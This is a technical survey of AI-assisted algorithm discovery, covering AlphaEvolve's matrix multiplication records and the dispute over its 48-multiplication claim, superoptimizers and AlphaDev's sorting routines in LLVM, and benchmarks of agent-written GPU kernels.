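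Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the fewest known multiplications for 38 sizes, used fewer for 14 and needed more for two. Four of the improvements beat records by Kauers and Moosbauer, and another lowered the count for 2×4 by 4×5 matrices from 33, which dated from 1971, to 32. AlphaEvolve used 156 multiplications for 6×6 matrices, compared with Moosbauer and Poole's 153, and 108 for 4×4 by 4×9 matrices, compared with the best known 104. The search programs often ran out of memory on sizes beyond 5×5.

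### The dispute over 48 multiplications

The best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. In the abstract of the AlphaEvolve paper, Google DeepMind calls it "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Taken literally, this is wrong, because methods that used 48 or fewer multiplications for such matrices had been known for decades.

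Winograd's older method, for example, uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

This uses three multiplications instead of two, but two of the three can be reused. If the x's come from a row of A and the y's from a column of B, then x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so the method computes each of them once. A 4×4 product needs two new multiplications for each of its 16 entries, two for each of the four rows and two for each of the four columns, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970, and Andreas Rosowski later published another method with 46.

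These methods work for complex numbers but fail on blocks, a limitation the mathematics blog cp4space also notes for Winograd's method. Multiplying out the first product in the identity gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂. The older methods therefore don't lower the exponent, while AlphaEvolve's does. Google DeepMind makes this distinction in a footnote to the paper but not in its public announcement. The defensible claim is that AlphaEvolve found a 4×4 method with fewer than 49 multiplications that works on blocks and is not limited to arithmetic modulo 2.

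Even that claim may need a qualification. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention in a footnote to *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that a similar result had been announced before. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a list of open problems, credits AlphaEvolve on its page *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* with the first such method over the complex numbers.

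A second objection was that a method with complex coefficients could easily add more work than it saves, because most matrices in practice hold real numbers and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed this problem within weeks. By studying the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method, they found a change of basis, like those AlphaTensor used in training, that turns it into one without complex numbers. The new version still has 48 multiplications but uses only fractions, and it works in any number system where division by 2 is possible. The same approach worked for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another version of the 4×4 method with smaller rounding errors.

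The reduction from 49 to 48 multiplications is small. It lowers the exponent from log 49 / log 4, about 2.807, to log 48 / log 4, about 2.792. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the method recursively down to single numbers takes about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or about 10% fewer. Smirnov's older method still has a lower exponent, 2.774.

Extra additions offset part of the saving. The operation count that Dumas and colleagues give works out to 315 additions and multiplications by constants per step, while two rounds of Strassen's method need 165 additions in the version with the fewest that cp4space lists. One step of the new method therefore saves one block product but requires about 150 more block operations. If the blocks have m rows, the saved product would take 2m³ − m² operations by the schoolbook rule, and the extra work takes 150m², so the two are equal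 at about m = 76. Above that size the new method needs fewer operations, but a single step saves at most one block product in 49, or about 2%. Memory traffic also makes block additions slower than their operation count suggests, so the blocks probably have to be much larger before the method saves time.

### Who built on whom

The table lists the main records for small matrix sizes in chronological order. "Ordinary" means the method works for real numbers.

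| Date | Matrices | Numbers | Found by | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 4×4 | ordinary | Strassen, two rounds | 49 |
| 1976 | 3×3 | ordinary | Laderman | 23 |
| 2021 | 5×5 | ordinary | Sedoglavic and Smirnov | 98 |
| October 2022 | 4×4 | modulo 2 | AlphaTensor | 47 |
| October 2022 | 5×5 | modulo 2 | AlphaTensor | 96 |
| October 2022 | 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | AlphaTensor | 63 |
| October 2022 | 5×5 | modulo 2 | Kauers and Moosbauer, from AlphaTensor's method | 95 |
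| December 2022 | 5×5 | ordinary | Kauers and Moosbauer | 97 |
| December 2022 | 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | Kauers and Moosbauer | 62 |
| February 2025 | 5×5 | ordinary | Moosbauer and Poole | 93 |
| February 2025 | 6×6 | ordinary | Moosbauer and Poole | 153 |
| May 2025 | 4×4 | complex | AlphaEvolve | 48 |
| May 2025 | 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | AlphaEvolve | 61 |
| May 2025 | 4×5 by 5×6 | ordinary | AlphaEvolve; Kauers and Wood | 90 |
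| June 2025 | 4×4 | ordinary | Dumas and colleagues, from AlphaEvolve's method | 48 |

Neither AlphaEvolve nor flip-graph search has a clear lead. AlphaEvolve matched Moosbauer and Poole on 5×5 matrices but did worse on 6×6. For 4×5 by 5×6 matrices, Kauers and Wood reached 90 multiplications at about the same time as AlphaEvolve, in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025). But flip graphs had not produced a 4×4 method with 48 multiplications. Part of the reason may be that these searches usually work modulo 2, where division by 2 is impossible, so the fractions in the version by Dumas and colleagues are undefined.

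People twice improved directly on a method from an AI system, once by reducing the number of multiplications from 96 to 95 and once by replacing complex numbers with fractions. AlphaEvolve built on people's work less directly. Records from flip-graph methods served as its baselines, but it started from a gradient-based search of the kind people had already been using.

AlphaEvolve's advantage over flip graphs is that it also works on problems other than matrix multiplication, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre. It is harder to judge how much human work it saves. Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. Both accounts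 can be true, since many scientific problems lack the obvious score that a well-defined problem like matrix multiplication has.

The best known method for multiplying 3×3 matrices has used 23 multiplications since 1976. The best proven lower bound is 19, and a method would need 21 or fewer to beat Strassen's exponent. Recent work has reduced the number of additions instead. *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sun, 2026) improved on earlier methods with 60, 59 and 58 additions. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents a large collection of 23-multiplication methods and cites others with 55 and 52 additions.

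The next goal for 4×4 matrices is 47 multiplications over the complex numbers, which Epoch AI still listed as unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI accepts only solutions with exact coefficients, not decimals. Methods with 47 multiplications are known for arithmetic modulo 2, but none of those that Kauers and Moosbauer tested could be extended even to arithmetic modulo 4, so they are not an obvious starting point. The minimum may be 48, though Epoch AI considers this unlikely. It also warns that someone might reach 47 with more computing power alone, without learning anything new about the mathematics.

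## Timed tests of short machine-code routines, from superoptimizers to AlphaDev

A processor runs machine instructions, elementary steps such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. A compiler translates a programmer's code into these instructions by general rules, and it often misses the shortest or fastest version. Short routines suit automated search because each candidate runs in a tiny fraction of a second, so a search can test millions of them. One improved routine in a popular library can also speed up many programs. Researchers can sometimes prove that such a routine is correct, as they can with matrix multiplication methods, but they have to time it to find out whether it is faster.

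### Trying every program

The name "superoptimizer" comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes an exhaustive search. One of its finds was a version of the sign function, which returns −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. The obvious program compares x with zero and then jumps to different instructions depending on the result. The superoptimizer's version, for Motorola's 68000 chips, has four instructions and no jumps:

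1. x ← x + x
2. d ← d − d − carry
3. x ← 0 − x − carry
4. d ← d + d + carry

The carry is a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction borrows, and to 0 otherwise. Negative numbers start with a 1 in binary, so doubling a negative x moves that 1 into the carry. The second step sets d to −1 if x was negative and 0 if not, whatever d held before. The third step borrows unless x and the carry are both zero, so afterwards the carry is 0 only if x was zero. The last step combines d and the carry.

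| | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry after step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d after step 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry after step 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d after step 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Few people would think of using the carry this way, but an exhaustive search finds the program. The search is practical because the superoptimizer first runs each candidate on a few inputs, which quickly rules out nearly all wrong programs. Only the few that pass need a careful check.

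That check matters because a program can pass many tests and still be wrong. For example, x + 1 is greater than x for every 32-bit signed number except 2,147,483,647, where adding 1 wraps around to a large negative number. A random test would hit that value about once in four billion tries. Souper, a superoptimizer for the open-source compiler project LLVM, therefore uses a logic solver, like the one AlphaTensor's team used to look for signs, to search for an input on which the old and new code give different answers. The solver can return such an input or prove that none exists.

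### Random changes and evolved programs

Exhaustive search stops being practical after a handful of instructions. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) reports that finding a five-instruction program to locate the last zero in a list would take about 400 million attempts on average if programs were tried in random order. MAKESPEARE, a search that makes random changes to a program and keeps the good ones, needed less than a thousandth as many. On a sorting task, it rediscovered comb sort, a method known since 1980. Its program first compares numbers far apart in the list, then shrinks the distance by about a quarter each round.

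STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2013), gives each candidate program a combined score for how wrong its answers are and how slow it is, with lower scores being better. It makes random edits, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It keeps every edit that lowers the score, and keeps an edit that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a setting. With β = 1, it keeps about 37% of edits that add 1 to the score and less than 1% of those that add 5. The search can therefore pass through slightly wrong programs to reach better ones.

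Genetic programming also combines candidates. John Koza, who developed it into a general method around 1990, represented programs as trees, so that swapping branches between two trees always produces programs that can run. For example, swapping the bracketed parts of (a + b) × c and a − (b × b) gives (b × b) × c and a − (a + b).

Around the same time, Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Hillis let the test inputs evolve as well, rewarding those that exposed faults, so the networks always faced hard cases. His best network for 16 numbers came close to the best human design but didn't beat it.

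Genetic improvement applies the same kind of search to finished software. William Langdon and Mark Harman used it on Bowtie2, a program that matches DNA fragments to a genome, and produced a version that ran many times faster on their test data. Such speedups may depend heavily on the test data, because the search can remove computation that other users need.

### How AlphaDev builds a routine

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that, like AlphaTensor, extends the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaDev treats writing a program as a game in which each move adds one instruction to the end of the program. The instructions are for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. After each move, the system runs the unfinished program on a set of test inputs. A neural network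 takes the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) and memory, and suggests the next instruction. A tree search explores the consequences.

The reward combines correctness and speed. For correctness, the system compares the program's output with the right answer on every test input. For speed, it either penalizes each extra instruction or measures the running time. Timing every candidate would be slow, so one part of the network learns to predict the running time, and the system times fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generates. The published timings come from 100 machines, and the reported figure is the 5th percentile of the measured times. Using a low percentile reduces the effect of other jobs on the machines, because those jobs can only slow a program down.

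Mankowitz and colleagues also removed illegal or redundant moves. For example, the program must read memory locations in order, because a different order only produces equivalent programs. Training took at most two days, with up to 16 TPU cores for learning and 512 processes playing games.

A sorting routine that only compares and moves numbers can be tested completely, because its behavior depends on the numbers' order and not on their values. Three numbers can be in 13 different orders, counting ties, and five numbers can be in 541. Testing the routine successfully on all of these orders proves that it is correct for every input.

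### The three-number sort

The C++ version of AlphaDev's three-number routine, which LLVM publishes, starts with numbers in positions x, y and z. It first swaps y and z if necessary, so that y ≤ z. Then it does the following:

1. Set t to the smaller of x and z.
2. Set z to the larger of x and z.
3. If t < y, leave x and y alone. Otherwise, put y into x and t into y.

If the input is 7, 9, 4, the first swap gives 7, 4, 9. Then t is 7 and z stays 9. Since 7 is not less than 4, the routine puts 4 into x and 7 into y, which gives 4, 7, 9.

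An ordinary sorting network would copy t into x before the last comparison, because x should end up with the smallest of the three numbers. AlphaDev's routine omits this copy. If t < y, then t must have come from x rather than z, because z was at least as large as y, so x already holds the smallest number. This omission is the "swap move", and it saves one instruction.

A small change to such a shortened routine can make it fail on ties. If step 3 used t ≤ y instead of t < y, the routine would still sort any three different numbers, but it would turn 5, 2, 2 into 5, 2, 5, losing one of the 2s. Testing only the six orderings of three different numbers would miss this error.

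The "copy move" relies on similar reasoning. Inside a network for eight numbers, a group of three comparators acts on four values A, B, C and D. One output is the larger of B and min(A, C, D). Earlier comparators guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so D can't affect the minimum. Leaving D out again saves one instruction.

The routine can do all this without jumps. A modern processor starts on later instructions before a comparison finishes. When the program can jump to one of two places, the processor predicts which one, and a wrong prediction wastes the work it has started. Predictions are often wrong when the data is random. A conditional move avoids this problem because it copies a number only if a comparison came out a certain way, and the program continues with the next instruction in either case.

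### Measured gains

The table compares AlphaDev's results with the human baselines that Mankowitz and colleagues chose. The first three rows are for lists of a fixed length, where the baseline is the best known sorting network written without jumps. The next three are for routines that accept lists of any length up to a maximum. VarInt is described below. AlphaDev searched separately for short programs and fast ones, so the last two columns describe different programs.

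| Routine | Instructions, baseline | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | not listed |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | not listed |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | not listed |
| Sort up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 67% |

The variable-length routines became much shorter but only slightly faster. One reason is that the baseline contains a separate network for each length and uses only one on a given list, so much of its code doesn't run each time. AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers shares code across lengths by sorting the first three and then, if there is a fourth, running a simplified routine to put it in place.

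VarInt stores whole numbers in as few bytes as possible, and Google's widely used Protocol Buffers format uses it. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one bit that indicates whether another byte follows, so 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2, which decode as (172 − 128) + 2 × 128. AlphaDev's decoder has no jumps and ran about three times as fast as the baseline on single values. The evidence that it is correct is weaker than for sorting, because the search tested it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases, not on every possible input.

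In its public announcement, DeepMind also claimed a faster routine for hashing, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup, and said Google had added the routine to its open-source Abseil library in 2023. The scientific paper mentions hashing only as a possible application and gives no measurements for it, so the claimed speedup is hard to assess.

To see whether reinforcement learning was necessary, DeepMind put a version of STOKE's random search into AlphaDev. Starting from scratch, the random search did consistently worse than AlphaDev, although it tried up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, the random search needed less computing than AlphaDev on the three fixed-length sorts and found routines of about the same speed. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length routines. Program length is a poor guide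 to speed in those routines, which put the random search at a disadvantage because it could optimize only for length, and DeepMind timed its programs afterwards.

### Why 70% became 1.7%

DeepMind translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ for libc++, LLVM's version of the standard C++ library. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

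The difference comes from how the library sorts a long list. It partitions the list by picking one number and moving smaller numbers to one side and larger ones to the other, then repeats this on each side until the pieces are small. If each partition split its piece exactly in half, a list of 262,144 numbers would need 16 rounds to reach pieces of four, and every round would go through nearly the whole list. The short routines run only on small pieces, mostly at the end.

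By Amdahl's law, if the short routines took 70% less time and the whole sort took 1.7% less, the routines accounted for roughly 0.017/0.7, or 2.4%, of the original running time. Their true share is probably larger, because 70% is the best result across several data types and processors, not the average. Still, even infinitely fast routines would have saved only a few percent of the time needed to sort a long list.

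### From code review to the 2026 library

AlphaDev's routines were in LLVM more than a year before the paper appeared. LLVM's page for the proposed change states that reinforcement learning generated the routines and reports improvements on random integers for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The volunteers and company engineers who maintain libc++ reviewed the code like any other contribution.

In January 2022, Klauser (2022) pointed out in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* that the benchmarks for lists of four numbers were "generally pretty bad". Arthur O'Dwyer replied that slower sorting of unrealistically short lists was acceptable if long lists were sorted faster. The result later became known for nearly the opposite, because its largest figure came from lists of five. In February, O'Dwyer found that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparator,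 the function that decides which of two items comes first. He asked for a correction and for an explanation of why an existing test hadn't caught the problem.

Louis Dionne approved the change on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer" now that it applied only to a few comparators known to benefit. Klauser added it to the library two days later. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, it was the first change to these routines in more than a decade.

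The routines have also stayed in the library through later changes. In August 2024, Klauser simplified the sorting code and renamed them. Dionne reversed this change in September because of a slowdown, according to LLVM's change log. Klauser (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, restored it in October, arguing that it fixed an earlier slowdown on large inputs, though it slowed small ones. The new version of the three-number routine also indicates whether it moved anything.

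In May 2026, a public code browser showed all three routines still in LLVM's source code. The library uses them for integers and floating-point numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted in ordinary ascending or descending order. For text, records and custom orderings, the library uses older routines with jumps. Because DeepMind submitted C++ code, each user's compiler generates the final machine instructions, which may differ from the ones AlphaDev found.

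### How much of the gain was new

The size of AlphaDev's improvement depends on the baseline. Compared with the best sorting networks, it saved one instruction out of 18 for three numbers, none for four and four out of 46 for five. The 70% figure is relative to libc++'s earlier routines, which used jumps. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain to both removing jumps and the swap move, but the main text of their paper doesn't separate their effects.

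Judging by the code, removing jumps probably mattered far more than removing instructions. The routine for four numbers is an ordinary network of five comparators without the swap move, so any gain there comes from avoiding jumps. The routine for five numbers uses the swap move three times. It corresponds to a 43-instruction program from AlphaDev, which DeepMind preferred to the 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. The 43-instruction program is three instructions, or about 7%, shorter than the baseline, which can't plausibly account for most of a 70% gain.

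People already knew that removing jumps helps. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues generated code for short lists from sorting networks and used it inside quicksort, the partitioning method described above. They expected no real advantage based on the number of comparisons and swaps alone, but the code was significantly faster in timed tests because it used conditional moves and let the processor carry out several instructions at once. An engineer could have added such networks to libc++ years before the AlphaDev project did. The project also contributed a small new improvement.

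A different change to libc++ had a much larger effect on long lists. In *Modify std::sort* (2022), a contributor with the username nilayvaish proposed a new way of partitioning numbers that avoids jumps. On 262,144 random 32-bit integers, the average time per number fell 52%, from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds. A 1.7% saving on the same task would be about one nanosecond. It is unclear whether the older code in this comparison already included AlphaDev's routines, but they could not change the result much. On an already sorted list of the same length, however, the new partitioning took 45% longer.

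The new partitioning also caused some programs with faulty comparators to read memory outside the list, and LLVM's *Revert the bitset sort optimization* removed it from version 16. The maintainers later added optional checks, and the partitioning is in the current code alongside AlphaDev's routines.

Critics have also questioned whether AlphaDev's routines are the fastest. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), Neri compared the three-number routine with a simple one written by hand in C++. The hand-written routine took 260,922 nanoseconds to sort 32,768 triples drawn at random from the 13 possible orders, and AlphaDev's took 272,347, about 4% longer. Two newer compilers turn the hand-written routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, which is another sign that the shortest program is not always the fastest. However, the difference is only about a third of a nanosecond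 per sort, and the figures come from a single run on an online service. They are better evidence that AlphaDev's routine has no clear lead than that Neri's is faster everywhere.

Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack returned to systematic enumeration in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025) and found routines that match or beat AlphaDev's. Reinforcement learning was therefore one of several workable approaches for programs this short. Its advantage should be greater for longer routines with jumps, where enumeration takes too much computation and random search fell behind in DeepMind's own comparison.

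Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, tested AlphaDev's routines for three to eight numbers outside DeepMind, using them inside two textbook sorting methods on a desktop computer. Quicksort on random data improved by at most about 25%, for lists of 10,000 numbers, and most versions improved by almost nothing. Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts both halves and merges them, became 1.5 to 2 times as fast. But the merge sort used as the baseline kept splitting until it reached single numbers, whereas real libraries switch to a simpler method for short pieces, so any reasonable routine for short lists would probably have helped.

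Part of the merge sort result also can't come from AlphaDev's routines. Repeatedly halving a list of 10,000 numbers produces pieces of 9 or 10, then 4 or 5, but never 6, 7 or 8. Yet Aly and colleagues report a substantial gain at that length for the version that uses only the routines for 6, 7 and 8 numbers. If the program follows their published pseudocode, that version never called an AlphaDev routine on the list, so the gain must have come from some other difference between the programs.

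## Benchmark tests of AI-written kernels for GPUs and TPUs

AlphaDev's sorting routines handle a few numbers that are already close to the processor. A GPU kernel may handle millions of numbers from a separate memory, and fetching them can take longer than doing arithmetic on them.

### What makes a kernel fast

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, A and B. Each entry of the result depends on one row of A and one column of B, which together hold 2,048 numbers. If the kernel fetches them from main memory separately for each of the roughly one million entries, it reads 2.1 billion numbers. Tiling reduces this by computing the result in blocks, for example of 128 × 128 entries. Each block needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B, or 262,144 numbers. The kernel loads these onto the chip in slices and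 uses each slice for every entry in the block. For all 64 blocks, it reads 16.8 million numbers, 128 times fewer, while doing the same arithmetic.

A kernel can also load data while it computes. Suppose each slice takes 3 microseconds to load and 4 to process. Ten slices take 70 microseconds if the kernel alternates between loading and processing. If it loads the next slice while processing the current one, the total falls to 3 + 10 × 4 = 43 microseconds. But two slices must then fit on the chip at once, which may force the kernel to use smaller tiles.

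Fusion avoids some memory transfers by doing several operations in one pass instead of writing each result to main memory and reading it back. FlashAttention, a family of expert-written kernels, uses tiling and fusion for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Nvidia reports that FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the theoretical peak of its Blackwell chips.

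The best design also depends on the inputs. When a language model reads a long prompt, it processes many tokens together, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When it writes one token at a time, the bottleneck is usually reading from memory, as Nvidia's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* explains.

Kernels suit automated search because a program can time each candidate and compare its output with that of a slow, simple version. Demand is also steady because new chips and new model designs need new kernels. According to *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), experts can spend weeks or months on a single kernel.

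### From KernelBench to a hardware limit

KernelBench, released in 2025, became the standard test. Its 270 problems are pieces of code in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. The main measure is the share of kernels that are correct and whose speedup over PyTorch exceeds a given threshold. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best models at first solved only about 20% of the problems correctly.

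Many of the problems come from older networks, and a kernel can beat PyTorch without using the features of new chips. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that PyTorch takes 4.3 times the minimum time the hardware allows on KernelBench's single operations, and 54.6 times the minimum on its third level, which contains larger models. A kernel twice as fast as PyTorch can still be far from the hardware limit. Some reported speedups also came from faults in the tests, which the next section covers.

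Nvidia's newer benchmark measures the distance to that limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models, each with up to about 16 input sizes, for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. "SOL" stands for speed of light, Nvidia's term for the shortest time the hardware allows. A program estimates it from the arithmetic and data movement a problem requires and the chip's peak rates. The score for one input size is

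S = (b − m) / ((t − m) + (b − m)),

where t is the kernel's time, b is the time of an optimized PyTorch baseline and m is the estimated minimum. If b is 100 microseconds and m is 20, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 40 scores 0.8, and one that takes 20 scores 1. Nvidia's own agent reached a median of 0.732.

### KernelFoundry and K-Search

KernelFoundry, from Intel, keeps an archive of varied programs, as AlphaEvolve does, but with categories designed for kernels. It rates each kernel from 0 to 3 on its use of memory, its changes to the original algorithm, and the coordination of its parallel threads. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 categories, and the archive keeps the best kernel found in each. One round has five steps:

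1. The system picks one or more parent kernels from the archive.
2. It writes a prompt with their code, their test results and some hints. If earlier kernels improved when they used more on-chip memory, for example, the prompt suggests tiling.
3. A language model writes several new kernels, and the system compiles, checks and times them.
4. A kernel scores 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.1 if its answers are wrong, and 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, s/2) if they are right, where s is its speedup over PyTorch.
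5. A program determines each kernel's category from its code. The kernel enters the archive if it beats the one already there.

Every ten kernels, a second language model revises the advice in the prompt. The formula in step 4 uses the default target of a twofold speedup, so a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch and one five times as fast both score 1, and the search ranks them equally.

Wiedemann and colleagues compared KernelFoundry with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system modeled on AlphaEvolve, on 20 KernelBench problems. After 10 rounds, KernelFoundry's kernels averaged 2.06 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 1.48 times for OpenEvolve's. After 40 rounds, the averages were 2.73 and 2.54, though KernelFoundry's reflected an extra step that tuned settings such as tile size. So the kernel-specific design mostly helped the search find good kernels sooner.

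An archive like this can still discard a good idea if its first version is slow or broken. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing plans separately from code. A language model maintains a tree of proposed changes, each with a priority, and repeatedly attempts the most promising one until several attempts in a row bring no improvement. It then adds, reranks or deletes plans. In one search, the model deleted a plan to split long sums among processors, then brought it back to refine a kernel that had since become faster. K-Search's kernels were on average 2.10 times as fast as OpenEvolve's.

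### CompoundingKernel

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system from Amazon, which ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. For each problem, a controller agent searches a database of every correct kernel so far, picks one as a parent or asks for a new design, and writes an instruction for what to try. A second agent follows the instruction, compiles and times its code, and stops at its first correct kernel. Separate programs check the kernel and, if it is correct, add it to the database with its timings and a link to its parent. The controller then assigns the next task. All the agents use Claude Opus 5.5.

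The search started with only the PyTorch code for each problem, although the model had been trained on public code and the agents could read the web. The agents never saw official scores, but people saw them, chose which kernels to submit, and assigned more agents to problems where the team was close behind the leader.

On 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel ranked first on the three public leaderboards it entered, which cover 209 problems, and first on 89 individual problems. Its kernels were 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline by geometric mean, though two were slower. The ranks can change within days. Earlier that month, CompoundingKernel had temporarily lost first place on each of the three leaderboards, and it regained the lead on two by publishing more of its kernels.

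| Problems | Number | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the estimated limit | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.04× | about 10× | 0.823 |
| Fused operations | 82 | 3.62× | about 10× | 0.819 |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 9.19× | about 38× | 0.910 |

The low-precision kernels have the highest score but run at only about a quarter of the estimated maximum speed. When the baseline is far from the maximum speed, the score rises very slowly near the top, so Qu and colleagues used the speedup itself to guide the search for most of the run.

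They also compared the controller with a fixed rule, a kind of tree search that favored fast kernels and those with few descendants. Each method had 24 hours per problem, and the controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38. But it also produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels, partly because the tree search had to finish each batch before starting the next. When the methods were compared at equal numbers of correct kernels, the controller won on only 15 problems. Its choices were therefore no better than the rule's, at least in this test, which used an early version of the system and one run per method.

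The number of kernels the system could test depended on how efficiently it used its GPUs, not on how many agents it ran. At one point, about five jobs were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling elsewhere. After the team moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search, but they haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

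Keeping slow kernels also helped. In one search, the best kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when the controller requested a new attention design. The first version of that design was only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline, but two steps later the design reached 13.97 times, and its descendants reached 27.36 times. For about a third of the 235 problems, the best kernel's ancestors included at least one that was more than 10% slower than the best kernel at the time.

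### Contests with expert code

ForgeKernel, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, has been compared with both PyTorch and the best expert-written kernels. The second comparison matters because a kernel can be faster than PyTorch but still slower than the best expert-written one. ForgeKernel uses one agent to plan a kernel's overall structure and another to write the code. An accepted kernel can then become the target to beat in the next run.

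| System | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeKernel | Nvidia's PyTorch baseline, 26 problems | 5.54× |
| ForgeKernel | expert libraries, 22 tests | 1.02× |
| KernelFoundry | PyTorch, 111 KernelBench problems | 2.32× |
| KernelFoundry | Intel's oneDNN library, 5 operations | 0.35× to 1.79× |
| JustGoal | open-source libraries, 10 operations | 0.77× to 2.34× |

*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 5.54× speedup by problem. Speedups range from 1.13× to 2.43× on eight plain matrix multiplications but reach 159× on one attention problem. A speedup that large reflects a slow baseline more than a fast kernel. Against expert libraries, ForgeKernel was at least as fast in 18 of 22 tests, with an average gain of 1.6%. These figures use the best run for each test.

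ForgeKernel's best-known result is from a livestreamed contest with FlashMLA, the attention code of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *ForgeKernel 实现零帧起手写算子* (杨, 2026), a press account of the developers' own demonstration, reports that ForgeKernel's first correct version took 1,834 microseconds. After 22.5 hours on one B200 GPU, ForgeKernel had cut this to 472 microseconds, 9.8% faster than FlashMLA's 518. A separate test in the ForgeKernel paper, on one fixed input size, shows a 15.5% lead after two generations of kernels.

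Such leads may not last, because experts also keep improving their code. DeepSeek's November version of FlashMLA for Huawei's Ascend 950 chip reaches 98.5% of the hardware limit when processing prompts, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026). Another kernel for the same calculation could be at most about 1.5% faster.

JustGoal, from the same group as ForgeKernel, tests how well a general coding agent does without special machinery. The agent is told to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing reference kernel, without looking at the reference's code. It writes its own tests. In one run, the agent got its kernel down to 153.8 microseconds, judged that the approach was near its limit, and switched to another set of chip instructions. The first new version took 235 microseconds, but the final one took about 96, compared with 125 for the reference.

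JustGoal's agent wrote kernels that were faster than the fastest open-source library on eight of ten operations. Its kernels ran at 0.77 times the library's speed on FlashAttention-4's forward pass and 0.99 times on Kimi Delta Attention, a newer kind of attention. Chen and colleagues also timed kernels written by other groups' agents, which gives those groups' claims some outside support. A kernel from Nvidia's AVO system was 1.18 times as fast as the library on FlashAttention-4's forward pass, and one from a system called CAKE was 1.27 times as fast on Kimi Delta Attention. At least one agent-written kernel was therefore faster than the library on each of the ten operations. However, JustGoal's agent had optimized each of its kernels for a single input size, while a library has to handle many.

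### New shapes, new chips and whole models

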